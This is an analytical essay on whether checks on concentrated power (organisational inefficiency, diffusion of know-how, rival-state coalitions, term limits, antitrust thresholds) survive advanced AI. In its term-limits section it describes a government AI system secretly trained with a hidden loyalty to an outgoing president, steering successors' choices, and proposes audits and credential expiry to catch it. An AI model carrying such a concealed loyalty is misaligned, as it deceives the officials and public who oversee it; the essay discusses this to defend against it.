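In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he considers some of the unstated premises implausible: that people still control events once AI systems outthink them, that people, not AI systems, own most capital, and that governments respect property claims of any size. If these premises are false, capital's share of income no longer indicates who has power. An heir may own a robot factory on paper while the AI system that runs it, or the government that guards it, decides what it makes. Mowshowitz also finds it odd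 that Albrecht asks how easily capital replaces labour in a scenario where it has already done so.

Scarce labour still restrains owners today, but this limit is unlikely to survive transformative AI. It would last longest if a few essential tasks continued to require people. Governments could try to steer inventors towards technologies that keep workers necessary, but Trammell and Patel call this hopeless as a permanent solution. As long as wages keep rising, building machines that replace workers becomes more profitable.

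### The inefficiency of very large organisations

Big organisations are harder to control, which offsets part of the advantage of their size. Senior managers see little of what happens below them, instructions change on their way down, and departments pursue their own interests. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this in 1967 as a loss at every level of a hierarchy. Suppose each manager supervises ten people, and 90% of the effort at each level serves the aims of the level above. An organisation with 1,000 workers needs three levels of supervision, and about 73% of its workers' effort serves the aims of the top. One with a million workers needs six levels, and the share falls to 53%. The larger organisation has 1,000 times as many workers but gets only about 730 times as much useful work from them.

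In *Balance of power*, an essay from December 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, counts such losses among the main reasons large actors did not absorb small ones in the past. He argues that automation is removing these losses by making coordination easier. In Williamson's model, raising the effort on target from 90% to 99% at each level would give the larger organisation 970 times as much useful work as the smaller one, so it would lose almost nothing because of its size.

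There is reason to expect such an improvement, because copies of one AI model have the same training, can read complete records of each other's work, and do not leave for a competitor. But they can all make the same mistake at once. If their aims differ from their owner's, adding copies makes the owner's problem worse.

Large organisations also struggle to gather the local knowledge that prices convey in a market. Trammell and Patel suggest AI could solve this too. They describe an economy in which the state owns all capital but AI entrepreneurs compete inside it, each following the prices and facts relevant to its own business. A giant company could presumably organise itself the same way. Nobody has tried this on a large scale, but if it worked, a single owner could have the benefits of a market without rivals.

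Start-ups also limit the power of incumbents. According to Trammell and Patel, a significant part of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand quickly, mostly by taking customers from established ones. Their founders and early employees become rich, which disrupts the ranking of old fortunes. Once AI systems can found and run companies, the proceeds from new firms go to whoever already owns the systems.

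Some advantages of size remain. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010, and he attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments. The danger is that automation could reduce the disadvantages of size while leaving these advantages in place. In the earlier example, the leader's growth gap is 5 points plus 0.1 times its share, and a drag of 0.2 times the share stops that share from growing past 50%. If the drag came from internal inefficiency and automation halved it, the leader's share would never stop growing.

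This check will probably weaken before the limit set by scarce labour does. Much of coordination is office work, such as reporting, scheduling and supervision, which AI can take over while people still do most physical jobs. An organisation would still have to build plants, obtain permits and move goods. This would slow its growth, but not necessarily more than it would slow the growth of smaller competitors.

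### The spread of know-how

Inventions used to spread beyond their inventors' control as employees took what they knew to other firms, competitors bought products and took them apart, and poorer countries imported foreign machines and methods. Buterin treats this diffusion as the other historical counterweight to large actors. He worries that modern products increasingly let people use a technology without giving them control over it. A farmer who buys a plough can examine it, repair it and have a blacksmith copy it, whereas a customer of an AI service receives answers from a model that runs on the company's computers and that the company can change or withdraw at any time.

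Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth railways made possible went to people who could now ship goods more cheaply, and little went to the railways' engineers or owners. If AI follows this pattern, its benefits could spread widely. But a merchant who profited from a railway had no say over where the line ran or what it charged.

Open-weight models are the main exception to Buterin's diagnosis. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a developer that publishes them lets anyone download, alter and run the model without permission. In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had matched the benchmark results of the best closed ones 5 to 22 months later. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average delay at about three months. The two studies used different measures, so they do not establish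 a trend, but neither shows closed models achieving results that open models cannot eventually match.

With faster progress, the same delay would leave a larger gap in capability. An open model three months behind has 84% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but only 50% if it doubles every three months.

Published comparisons probably understate how far followers are behind the leading companies, because they leave out the models that those companies keep for internal use. Anyone who downloads a model also needs computers to run it. A company with a thousand times as many chips as its rival can run roughly a thousand times as many copies of an equally good model, and it can use some of them to research the next one.

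Diffusion also depends on decisions that developers can reverse. A company that publishes its weights to win users may stop when it takes the lead. Trammell and Patel describe a similar incentive in finance. They report that the share of American corporate capital in privately held firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, mainly because more of a firm's value now lies in technology that loses value when others learn the details. Secrecy is imperfect, though, because rivals can hire away staff, steal weights or train a model on the answers of a better one. This last technique, known as distillation, lets rivals gain some know-how even from a closed service.

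The spread of know-how between countries has relied on workers. Over the past 75 years or so, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and techniques made their underused labour much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that this catch-up will slow or end once capital replaces labour, since a country's relative income will then depend mainly on how much capital it started with. Some countries will still have energy or minerals to offer, but owners of natural resources receive only about 5% of world income.

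Of the four checks, the spread of know-how has the best chance of outlasting the automation of work, because software remains easy to copy. The spread can stop one company from monopolising a capability for years, but it cannot equalise power between actors with very different amounts of computing capacity. It also lasts only while some capable developer chooses to publish or fails to keep its secrets, unless a law requires sharing.

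### Coalitions of rival states

According to balance-of-power theory, states that have no government above them must look after their own survival. When one state threatens to dominate, the others build up their own forces or join together against it. Kenneth Waltz, who gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1979, expected weaker states to side with each other because the stronger side is the one that threatens them. If he is right, the balance results from each state's fear, and nobody has to plan it.

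The standard example of balancing is the series of European coalitions that fought revolutionary France and then Napoleon from 1792 until his final defeat in 1815. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), by William Wohlforth and his co-authors, tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere, using eight cases from international systems outside modern Europe that covered more than 2,000 years. The results contradicted any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. Balancing sometimes worked, but one state often came to dominate its system and stayed dominant for a long time.

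States can fail to unite against a rising power because each would rather leave resistance to others, and because they may disagree about who the real threat is. In ancient China, six major rivals repeatedly allied against the state of Qin. Qin broke up the alliances with bribes, threats and separate deals, and conquered all six between 230 and 221 BC. Several Greek states helped Rome against Macedon and the Seleucid kingdom because they feared these neighbours more than a distant republic, and Rome later ruled them all.

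Wohlforth and his co-authors also found that a conqueror's administrative ability mattered a great deal. Many would-be empires stopped growing because they could not govern and tax the territory they had taken. Qin had unusually effective officials, so its conquests made it stronger. AI could give a conqueror the equivalent of a large and obedient civil service, and so remove a limit that helped stop some of the expansion that rival coalitions are credited with stopping.

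Time is the other difficulty. Take a state with a quarter of world output and use the share formula to find when it would outproduce its opponents:

| Growth gap (points a year) | All other states combine | States with half of the remaining output combine |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 years | 8 years |
| 15 | 7.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 50 | 2.2 years | 10 months |
| 100 | 13 months | 5 months |

With a gap of 5 points, the other states could fail several times and still recover, as Napoleon's enemies did. With a gap of 50 points, even a universal coalition would have little more than two years, and a realistic one less than a year. Within that time its members would have to notice the threat, agree on a response and carry it out. They might not see a breakthrough inside a data centre as they would an army gathering at a border. The leader could also divide its rivals, as Qin did, in this case by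 offering some of them access to its AI in return for staying out.

Economic pressure would weaken for the same reason. Trammell and Patel observe that large countries can now sanction a small one at little cost, because its population limits its output. A country that used robots to outgrow the rest of the world, as in Forethought's model, could threaten the states that tried to sanction it.

Output is an imperfect measure of power, however, and weaker states have some ways to respond quickly. A state with nuclear weapons can deter an attack from a much richer one, at least until the richer one can disable or intercept those weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligent AI, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. A single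 rival could do this without a coalition. But it would have to know where the important computers were and accept the risk of war, and if it misjudged the leader's progress, it could start a needless conflict.

Rival states can therefore obstruct a slow rise to power, but they can't be relied on to stop a fast one. Their best opportunity comes early, while the leader still depends on foreign suppliers. Advanced chips require factories in Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so a few governments could slow the leader by withholding chips or machines, even without matching its output or its army. They would lose that leverage once the leader could make the chips itself.

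## Testing term limits

A term limit is the simplest limit that legislators have designed. It takes effect on a set date, so nobody needs to prove that a president has done anything wrong, and the office passes to someone else with all its powers.

### How a term limit works

The most common term limit allows a president two terms. Some countries let a former president return after sitting out a term, and several in Latin America allow only one term. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, report that over 60% of constitutions with a directly elected president contain a term limit. They attribute much of term limits' force to their clarity. China's government, for example, routinely violates its constitution's free-speech clause without amending it. But a president staying past ten years would have been an obvious violation, so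 the legislature formally removed the limit before Xi Jinping's second term as president ran out, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favour.

The US Constitution originally set no limit on presidential terms. Thomas Jefferson thought this was one of its biggest defects, because he saw no other way to curb a president's ambition. Alexander Hamilton defended the omission in *Federalist* No. 72 (1788). He argued that a president who hoped for re-election had a reason to behave well, while one who had to leave might enrich himself or try to seize power. He also argued that a limit would deprive the country of experienced leaders, perhaps in the middle of a war.

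George Washington retired after two terms, and no president won a third until Franklin Roosevelt, who won four elections between 1932 and 1944. The Twenty-Second Amendment, ratified in 1951, turned the custom into law. It provides that no person "shall be elected to the office of the President more than twice". Anyone who has served more than two years of another president's term can be elected president only once.

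The Twenty-second Amendment limits how many times someone can be elected president, which leaves some room to argue that they could reach the office in other ways. The legal scholar Akhil Amar has suggested that a politician could hold power for up to sixteen years by alternating between the presidency and the vice-presidency. Nobody has tried this, and the Twelfth Amendment may block part of the route because it bars anyone ineligible for the presidency from the vice-presidency.

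Donald Trump won in 2016 and 2024, so the amendment bars him from being elected again, and his term ends on 20 January 2029. In August 2026 he called the law against a third term "very strong", according to Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026). In October he told a crowd in Iowa that he believed he could run again, while acknowledging that the law forbids it (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump says he has the right to run for a third term* (2026), citing CNN). His remarks have no legal effect, and repealing the amendment would require two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But hints about running again can still hold back potential successors. A professor told Roll Call that Roosevelt's hedging before the 1940 election kept other Democrats "frozen".

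### How presidents stay in office

Versteeg and colleagues looked at every country that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000. They found 234 cases in 106 countries in which an incumbent's last permitted term was due to end, and read news reports and scholarship on each. They counted an attempt to stay only if the president took a concrete step, such as starting the process of amending the constitution. Jokes and suggestions from supporters did not count. The data end in August 2018.

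Versteeg and colleagues counted 60 attempts to evade term limits in 234 cases, or about a quarter, and 40 of the attempts succeeded. Among incumbents who reached the end of their term, they put the proportion who tried at about a third, and at about half outside the strongest democracies. None of these leaders ignored the constitution outright, although an earlier study found nine who did between 1870 and 1993.

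| Strategy | What the president does | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Changes the constitution to extend or remove the limit | 40 | 25 | About 60% |
| Blank slate | Brings in a new constitution and restarts the count | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Courts | Gets judges to interpret the limit away | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Faithful agent | Installs a successor who will take orders | 6 | 2 | 33% |
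| Delay | Postpones the election | 3 | 3 | 100% |

(Each attempt appears under its main strategy. Elsewhere the paper counts five faithful-agent attempts, also with two successes.)

The blank slate and delay strategies have perfect records, but only eight cases between them. A president who can bring in a new constitution is likely to be unusually strong already, so these success rates partly reflect the presidents' strength rather than their methods. Delay usually extends a president's time in office by a couple of years at most, though Angola's José Eduardo dos Santos used a civil war and its aftermath to put off elections for a decade.

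### What has stopped them

Popular resistance defeated 12 of the 15 amendments that failed. The president's own party defeated two, and a court defeated one. In Paraguay in 2017, President Horacio Cartes had majorities in both chambers and the support of two former presidents who also wanted to run again. Thousands protested, and some set fire to the Senate's part of the Congress building. The Catholic Church also opposed the amendment, and Cartes gave it up in a letter to the archbishop of Asunción. In Burkina Faso in 2014, protesters burned down the parliament, and the army then forced out President Blaise Compaoré, who had ruled for 27 years.

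Colombia's was the only national court to stop a president from getting around term limits. In 2010 it blocked a referendum on a third term for Álvaro Uribe, whose approval rating was 90% by some reports, and he stepped down. When Niger's constitutional court ruled against Mamadou Tandja in 2009, he replaced the judges and held his referendum anyway. Courts more often took the president's side, and they played some part in 30% of the successful attempts to get around term limits.

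This is strong evidence against relying on courts alone, but it probably understates their value. A president who expects to lose in court may never try, and the data cannot show that deterrence. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) found that leaders in consolidated democracies obey term limits very often. In Senegal, the Constitutional Council, with strong support from civil society, stopped President Macky Sall from delaying the February 2024 election, and the country voted in March.

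### The record since 2018

That case comes from *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a report for Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world. They count at least 36 countries whose current leaders have changed the rules on term limits or benefited from such changes. More than 85% of the presidents trying to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free", and the rest govern "Partly Free" ones. The count covers only leaders now in power, so it does not show whether attempts have become more common since 2018.

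El Salvador's constitution barred immediate re-election when Nayib Bukele became president in 2019. His party's legislators replaced the judges of the constitutional court in 2021, and the new judges let him run again in 2024. In July 2025 the legislature abolished term limits and lengthened terms from five years to six. It also ended second-round votes and brought the next election forward by two years, as Dominican Republic Post's *El Salvador's Bukele seeks third term after constitution change* (2026) reports.

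Bukele filed for a third term on 19 November 2026, according to La Nación's *Nayib Bukele formaliza su candidatura para un tercer mandato* (2026). The electoral tribunal has registered his candidacy (Europa Press' *El TSE de El Salvador oficializa la inscripción de la candidatura* (2026)). The election is on 28 February 2027, and a win could keep him in power until 2033.

Bukele's crackdown on gangs has made him very popular, and he will probably win. Term limits matter most for leaders whom voters would otherwise keep, but popular resistance protects the limits poorly in those cases because few people will protest to defend them against a leader they like. Opponents of term limits conclude that voters should be free to choose. Supporters usually reply that a long-serving president can fill the courts and state agencies with loyalists, after which voters may no longer have a fair choice.

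### Term limits and advanced AI

A term limit applies to a named office, so a leader can keep power by moving to another one. Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008, when he reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms, and returned as president in 2012. In Togo, a new constitution in 2024 moved executive power to a post with no term limit, and President Faure Gnassingbé took that post. Advanced AI would make this problem worse, because more of the power could belong to actors with no terms. The head of an AI company can stay in the job for decades, the company can last indefinitely, and its owners can keep copying an AI system. A term limit for company heads would change who directs a company's power but wouldn't reduce that power.

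The drag of a term limit is also uneven, because the limit removes all the powers of the office on one day and none before then. The enforcement lag is short, since an American president leaves office at noon on 20 January, but that day may come too late. Suppose a president's allies control 10% of the country's computing capacity. If their capacity outgrows everyone else's by 5 points a year, they have about 14% after eight years. If the gap is 50 points a year, they have about 45% after one four-year term and 86% after two.

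AI could do the most damage to the enforcement of term limits. A government with AI surveillance could identify the organisers of a protest before it grew. Compaoré fell when his army turned against him, but a president who had replaced soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems might not face that risk. Term limits are especially vulnerable to these changes because crowds have enforced them much more often than courts have.

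Making a limit harder to repeal offers only partial protection. Rwanda required a three-quarters vote in both chambers of parliament and a referendum to change its limit. Paul Kagame's supporters won both, with 98.9% of the referendum vote. Niger's constitution prohibited amending its limit, so President Mamadou Tandja brought in a new constitution. High barriers work best where a president does not already control the legislature and the courts.

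### A successor that stays loyal

The faithful agent strategy has the lowest success rate of the five, largely because successors and parties have ambitions of their own. In 2002 Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, chose the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta to succeed him because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior colleagues who had wanted the job joined the opposition, and Kenyatta lost. Kenyatta became president in 2013, but by then he was no longer Moi's ally. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's party turned against him after he chose his wife as his successor. Putin's plan worked because Dmitry Medvedev stayed loyal for four years as president and the constitution allowed Putin to return.

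An AI system could avoid several of these problems. Suppose a president's staff secretly train an AI system to favour the president's interests, and the government uses it to draft orders, screen job candidates and summarise intelligence. The system does not have to win an election or placate rivals in the party. It stays in place after the president leaves, because the new president inherits the ministries' software. The new president still signs every decision, but chooses among options that the old president's system has prepared.

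This scenario is a prediction about what AI could make possible, and the plan could fail. The new president could retrain the system or switch it off if someone noticed the problem. A hidden loyalty might not survive an update, and secret training could give the system aims nobody wanted. Much would depend on how well the new administration could inspect the system it inherited.

### Repairs

One fix is to apply term limits to control of the government's AI systems, whatever the person's job title. After a total of eight years with the power to change a system's instructions, retrain it or authorise it to use force, a person would permanently lose access. The count would not restart if a president became prime minister, as Putin did.

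Access could also expire automatically at the end of each term. The systems would then accept new instructions only after the incoming president and an independent body, such as a legislative committee, had both approved new credentials. A president who wanted to overstay would need other people's active help, not just their inaction. The weak point is whoever manages the credentials, so several people whom the president cannot dismiss should share the job. The law would also need to name an interim commander so that a missed deadline would not leave air defences without anyone in control.

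Another repair is to require a handover and a fresh audit of the government's AI systems between administrations. The next American presidential election is on 7 November 2028, and the new term begins 74 days later. During that time the outgoing administration would stop changing the systems and hand over their weights, instructions, training records and activity logs, with a list of everyone who has access. Independent auditors would check that the systems in use match the records, and test the systems for hidden loyalties. If they found a problem, the new administration could go back to an older copy it trusted or switch suppliers.

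The end of every term should trigger the audit, even if the president wins re-election. Otherwise a president who overstayed would never face one. An audit cannot prove that a system is safe, because testers cannot try every situation in which a hidden loyalty might affect its behaviour. Running systems from several suppliers and comparing their answers would help. With rapid AI progress, auditors would also have to check systems much more often than once every four years.

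For companies, the closest equivalent to a term limit is an expiry date on founders' super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary shares. A founder who owns 15% of a company in shares with ten votes each has about 64% of the votes if all other shares have one. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that this arrangement gets harder to justify over time, because a founder's skills can become outdated and the founder can sell many shares without losing control. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large American shareholders, recommends that such shares lose their extra votes within seven years of a company's stock market listing. The founder in this example would then go from 64% of the votes to 15% on a date known in advance.

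Such a rule needs protection against the tricks presidents use to evade term limits. If shareholders can vote to extend the arrangement, each share should have one vote, or the founder will decide the result. A founder might also move the best AI systems into a new company to restart the time limit, so the law should count years of control across connected companies. It would also have to cover private companies, or a founder could avoid the limit by never listing. Even a well-designed rule would only transfer control to other shareholders, without making the company smaller.

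Operators could also set term limits for AI systems, such as retiring each model after two years. But developers often use one model to help train the next, and the old model could pass on a hidden loyalty. Operators would therefore need to audit each replacement.

### The loss of experience

Hamilton's concern about losing experienced leaders still applies. Versteeg and colleagues describe a general consensus in South Korea that a single five-year term is too short to govern effectively. A country in the middle of a rapid AI transition might be especially reluctant to replace the few leaders who understood it. Allowing two terms and keeping career officials in their jobs both reduce the loss of experience, and former leaders can give advice without having access to the systems. AI could also help by preserving knowledge that used to be lost when people left office. But a new leader who relied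 on an AI system for that knowledge would be easier to mislead, which makes the audit more important.

Hamilton's warning about temptation is harder to answer. A president who must give up a very powerful AI system on a known date has a strong reason to misuse it before then. Legislators could require outside approval for any change to the government's AI systems during the last year of a president's final term. They could also let presidents return to office after a gap, which the legal scholars Rosalind Dixon and David Landau argue would make them more likely to obey the limit. Putin used such a gap to keep power through Medvedev, so any right to return should depend on giving up all access to the government's AI systems during it.

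## Testing competition-law thresholds

Companies have no term limits, so competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restrains them mainly by size. Some thresholds require companies to report a merger, some create a presumption that a merger is harmful, and others can impose lasting duties on a large company.

| Threshold | Trigger | What follows automatically | What officials or judges still decide |
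|---|---|---|---|
| US merger notification (2026) | A deal worth $133.9 million between companies of a certain size, or any deal above $535.5 million | A report and a 30-day wait | Whether to investigate and sue |
| US presumption of harm | A set level and rise in the concentration index, or a merged share above 30% | The agencies presume harm | Whether to sue, and whether the presumption holds in court |
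| EU gatekeeper designation | Turnover or market value, plus numbers of users | A presumption that the company is a gatekeeper | Whether the company has rebutted it, and later whether it obeys |
| UK strategic market status | Turnover of £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide | Nothing | Whether to investigate, whether to designate and which duties to impose |

### Reporting a merger

National Law Review's *FTC Approves Revised HSR Filing Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026) lists this year's US thresholds for reporting deals. Companies must report a deal worth at least $133.9 million if one side has sales or assets of at least $26.8 million and the other at least $267.8 million. They must report a deal worth more than $535.5 million whatever the companies' size. They must then wait 30 days before completing the deal, according to Lewis Rice's *FTC Increases HSR Thresholds and Filing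 Fees for 2026* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) adjusts the thresholds every year in line with gross national product, as Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) explains. If AI made the whole economy grow much faster, the thresholds would therefore keep pace without a new law.

The report and the wait are automatic, but to stop a merger, the FTC or the Justice Department has to choose to investigate and then persuade a court. Such challenges sometimes succeed. In 2020 the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, whose designs are in most of the world's smartphones, for $40 billion. The FTC sued in December 2021, British and EU authorities were also investigating, and Nvidia dropped the deal in February 2022.

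### The concentration index

To judge whether a merger would leave too few competitors, the American agencies use the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index. They square each company's percentage share of the market and add up the results. Take four companies with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

If the two smallest merge, the index becomes

40² + 30² + 30² = 3,400

The rise of 400 is twice the product of the merging companies' shares (2 × 20 × 10).

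Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if the index ends above 1,800 and rises by more than 100. They also presume harm if the merged company has more than 30% of the market and the index rises by more than 100. The merger in the example meets the first test but not the second, because the merged company has exactly 30%.

These levels date from 2023. The 2010 guidelines had set them at 2,500 and 200, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Wohlleben (2025), in *The Structural Presumption*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, Donald Trump's FTC chair, kept the stricter levels for the sake of stability.

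The test contains a simple form of rising resistance. Because the rise in concentration depends on both companies' market shares, a larger buyer triggers the presumption with a smaller purchase. In a concentrated market, a company with a 10% share can buy a rival with up to 5% before the presumption applies. That limit falls to 1.25% for a company with 40% and to about 0.6% for a company with 80%.

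But the guidelines do not bind courts, and the merging companies can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that new competitors are about to enter. The 30% test also has little support. It comes from a 1963 Supreme Court case about two Philadelphia banks, in which the index rose by roughly 600, so a judge might hesitate to apply it to a rise of 101.

The result also depends on how the agencies define the market. Suppose a judge decides that the market in the example is twice as large, and that hundreds of tiny companies share the added half. All four shares halve, the index after the merger is only about 850, and the rise is exactly 100. The presumption no longer applies, although the companies and their customers are the same.

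### Designation by size

A company can fall under the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, without buying anything. The law covers a list of "core platform services", such as search engines, app stores, social networks and cloud computing. A company that runs one of them is presumed to be a "gatekeeper" if it has

- a yearly turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion, or a market value of at least €75 billion;
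- at least 45 million monthly end users in the EU; and
- at least 10,000 business users there.

These figures are from the Council of the EU's *Digital Markets Act* page. According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 2 (Art. 3)*, the company's turnover must reach €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, and it must offer the service in at least three member states. It must also have met the user threshold in each of the last three years.

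Gatekeepers must not favour their own products, and they must let rival services work with theirs and customers move their data. The Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. Once a company passes the gatekeeper threshold, it must also tell the Commission about every digital company it plans to buy, even those too small to meet the usual threshold for reporting a merger.

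Companies that meet the numerical thresholds in the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) can still argue that they are not gatekeepers. In its annual report on the DMA for 2025, the European Commission says that several services met the thresholds but were not designated because they were not important gateways. It also removed the designation of one service that had fallen below the thresholds. The law therefore does not impose permanent duties on companies that meet the thresholds only temporarily.

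Britain, by contrast, uses turnover figures only to exclude smaller companies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must then show that a company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. An investigation can take nine months, and the resulting "strategic market status" lasts five years. The CMA can write duties to fit each company, but the process starts only when it decides to open an investigation.

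### Why monopolisation law is not automatic

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market in the United States, but a large market share alone is not an offence. Since a Supreme Court ruling of 1966, the government has had to prove that a company has monopoly power in a defined market and gained or kept it by improper means rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes Google's argument on appeal that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws."

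There is a good reason not to make a high market share illegal in itself. If a company broke the law by reaching 60% of a market, one with 59% would have a motive to stop improving its product. But this means that no share, however high, triggers the law by itself.

The government's search case against Google shows how long proof can take.

| Stage | Date | Time since filing |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department and states sue | October 2020 | |
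| Judge finds that Google broke the law | August 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
| Judge decides the remedy | September 2025 | 4 years 10 months |
| Earliest date both sides requested for the appeal hearing | 9 December 2026 | 6 years 1 month |

The last date comes from Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Even this timetable understates the delay. Judge Amit Mehta found that Google already handled 80% of American searches in 2009, so a rule triggered by market share would have taken effect at least eleven years before the government sued. By 2020 the figure was nearly 90%.

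Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had protected its monopoly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. As a remedy, he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with rivals, but he let the company keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. He held back partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search engines.

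Enforcers have asked the appeals court to stop Google sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports the states' argument that Google will otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". This is a form of the conversion problem, because a remedy that deals only with past contracts leaves the company with money to buy new defaults.

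A second case, about Google's advertising software, moved faster. The government sued in January 2023 and won in April 2025, but in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema also refused to break up the company. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, argues that neither remedy matches the seriousness of the offence. He works for the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that supported the government in both cases.

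### A market that changed during the case

The FTC sued Meta (then called Facebook) in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency had reviewed both deals when they were made and had not blocked either. It now argued that Meta had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family, where its main rival was Snapchat.

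Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. He held that the agency had to prove that Meta currently had a monopoly, regardless of its position when it made the purchases or when the case began. By the time of the trial, posts from friends took up only 17% of Americans' time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers, as it would on TikTok or YouTube. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, many of its users turned to Meta's apps. Boasberg concluded that Meta's apps competed in the same market as TikTok and YouTube, and that Meta had no monopoly in it.

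He may well have been right about social media. TikTok had become a serious rival without the court's help, and a break-up based on the market of 2012 could have addressed a problem that no longer existed. But his reasoning could make the same law hard to use against a dominant AI actor. Experts need years to gather evidence on who competes with whom, and in that time the main AI product may change from a chatbot to an agent that does office work and then to something else. A company could hold a monopoly at each stage while the government was still trying to prove the monopoly it held at the previous one.

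The Justice Department and the FTC have now failed in all three of their attempts to break up big technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, and trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come. In two of the three cases, the government had proved that the company broke the law, so a finding of illegality does not guarantee that the company will become smaller.

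### Growth without a merger

Growing by winning customers never triggers merger review. In the four-company market above, suppose the leader goes from 40% to 60% and takes business from the others in proportion to their size. The index rises from 3,000 to about 4,200, three times the rise that the merger caused, but the company has nothing to report. If the leader grew 50 percentage points a year faster than the others, this shift would take about 20 months.

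Nvidia's 83% share of the market for AI chips, for example, adds 6,889 to the index by itself, nearly four times the level at which the American agencies call a market highly concentrated. Regulators kept Nvidia from buying Arm, but it still reached that share by selling more of its own chips. An AI system that a company keeps for internal use would add nothing to the index.

### Deals that avoid review

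In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI start-up Inflection, along with most of the company's staff. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence to use Inflection's models. If it had bought the company at that price, it would have had to report the purchase. But the licence was not exclusive, and hiring people does not ordinarily count as buying a business.

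The CMA decided in September 2024 that the team and its know-how amounted to a business, so it could review the deal as a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong enough competitor for its loss to matter. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but Inflection's turnover was below the EU thresholds. Several countries had asked the Commission to review it anyway, but withdrew their requests after a court ruling restricted such referrals.

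Minority stakes can have a similar effect. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired Scale's chief executive. Under American law, companies have to report a share purchase only if the shares carry votes, and these did not. Meta did not gain formal control, but several competitors that had been sending their data to Scale soon looked for other suppliers.

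American agencies can still challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but they first have to learn of it and then choose to act, so the check is discretionary rather than automatic. The British decision suggests a simple fix, which is to define a merger in law by what moves from one company to another, including staff and know-how, whatever the contract is called. But this covers only growth by acquisition, and a company with the best AI may have little need to buy other companies.

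### Falling prices

Economists usually expect a monopolist to charge too much, so regulators look for high or rising prices. But AI prices have been falling fast. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 estimated that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens (word fragments) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%.

Falling prices benefit customers but make market power hard to see. Suppose a service costs $100 this year, and strong competition would bring it down to $5 next year, but a dominant company charges $10 instead. Its customers see the price fall by 90% and don't notice that they are paying twice the competitive price.

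Fast change also disrupts the usual way of defining a market. American agencies ask whether a single owner of a group of products could profitably raise prices by about 5%. If so, the group is a market. If too many customers would switch to something else, the agencies add the substitutes and ask again. This works for cement, but it is much harder for a free chatbot or a product whose quality and price change by more than 5% in a month.

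### Europe and Britain turn to cloud and AI

The latest European case concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure, the EU's two largest cloud services, which rent out the computers that many AI developers use. Amazon and Microsoft are already gatekeepers for other products, but their cloud services do not reach the DMA's numerical thresholds. This is a surprising gap in a law that The Next Web's *Brussels moves to put AWS and Azure under its toughest tech rules* (2026) describes as built around hard numbers. One weakness of counting users is that millions of people can depend on a cloud provider without opening an account with it.

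The DMA lets the Commission designate such services after an investigation. According to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), customers find it costly to leave AWS and Azure, and the two keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. Amazon objects that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could deter investment. Microsoft says the Commission has overlooked competition from Google's cloud service and Gemini models, as TechSpot reports.

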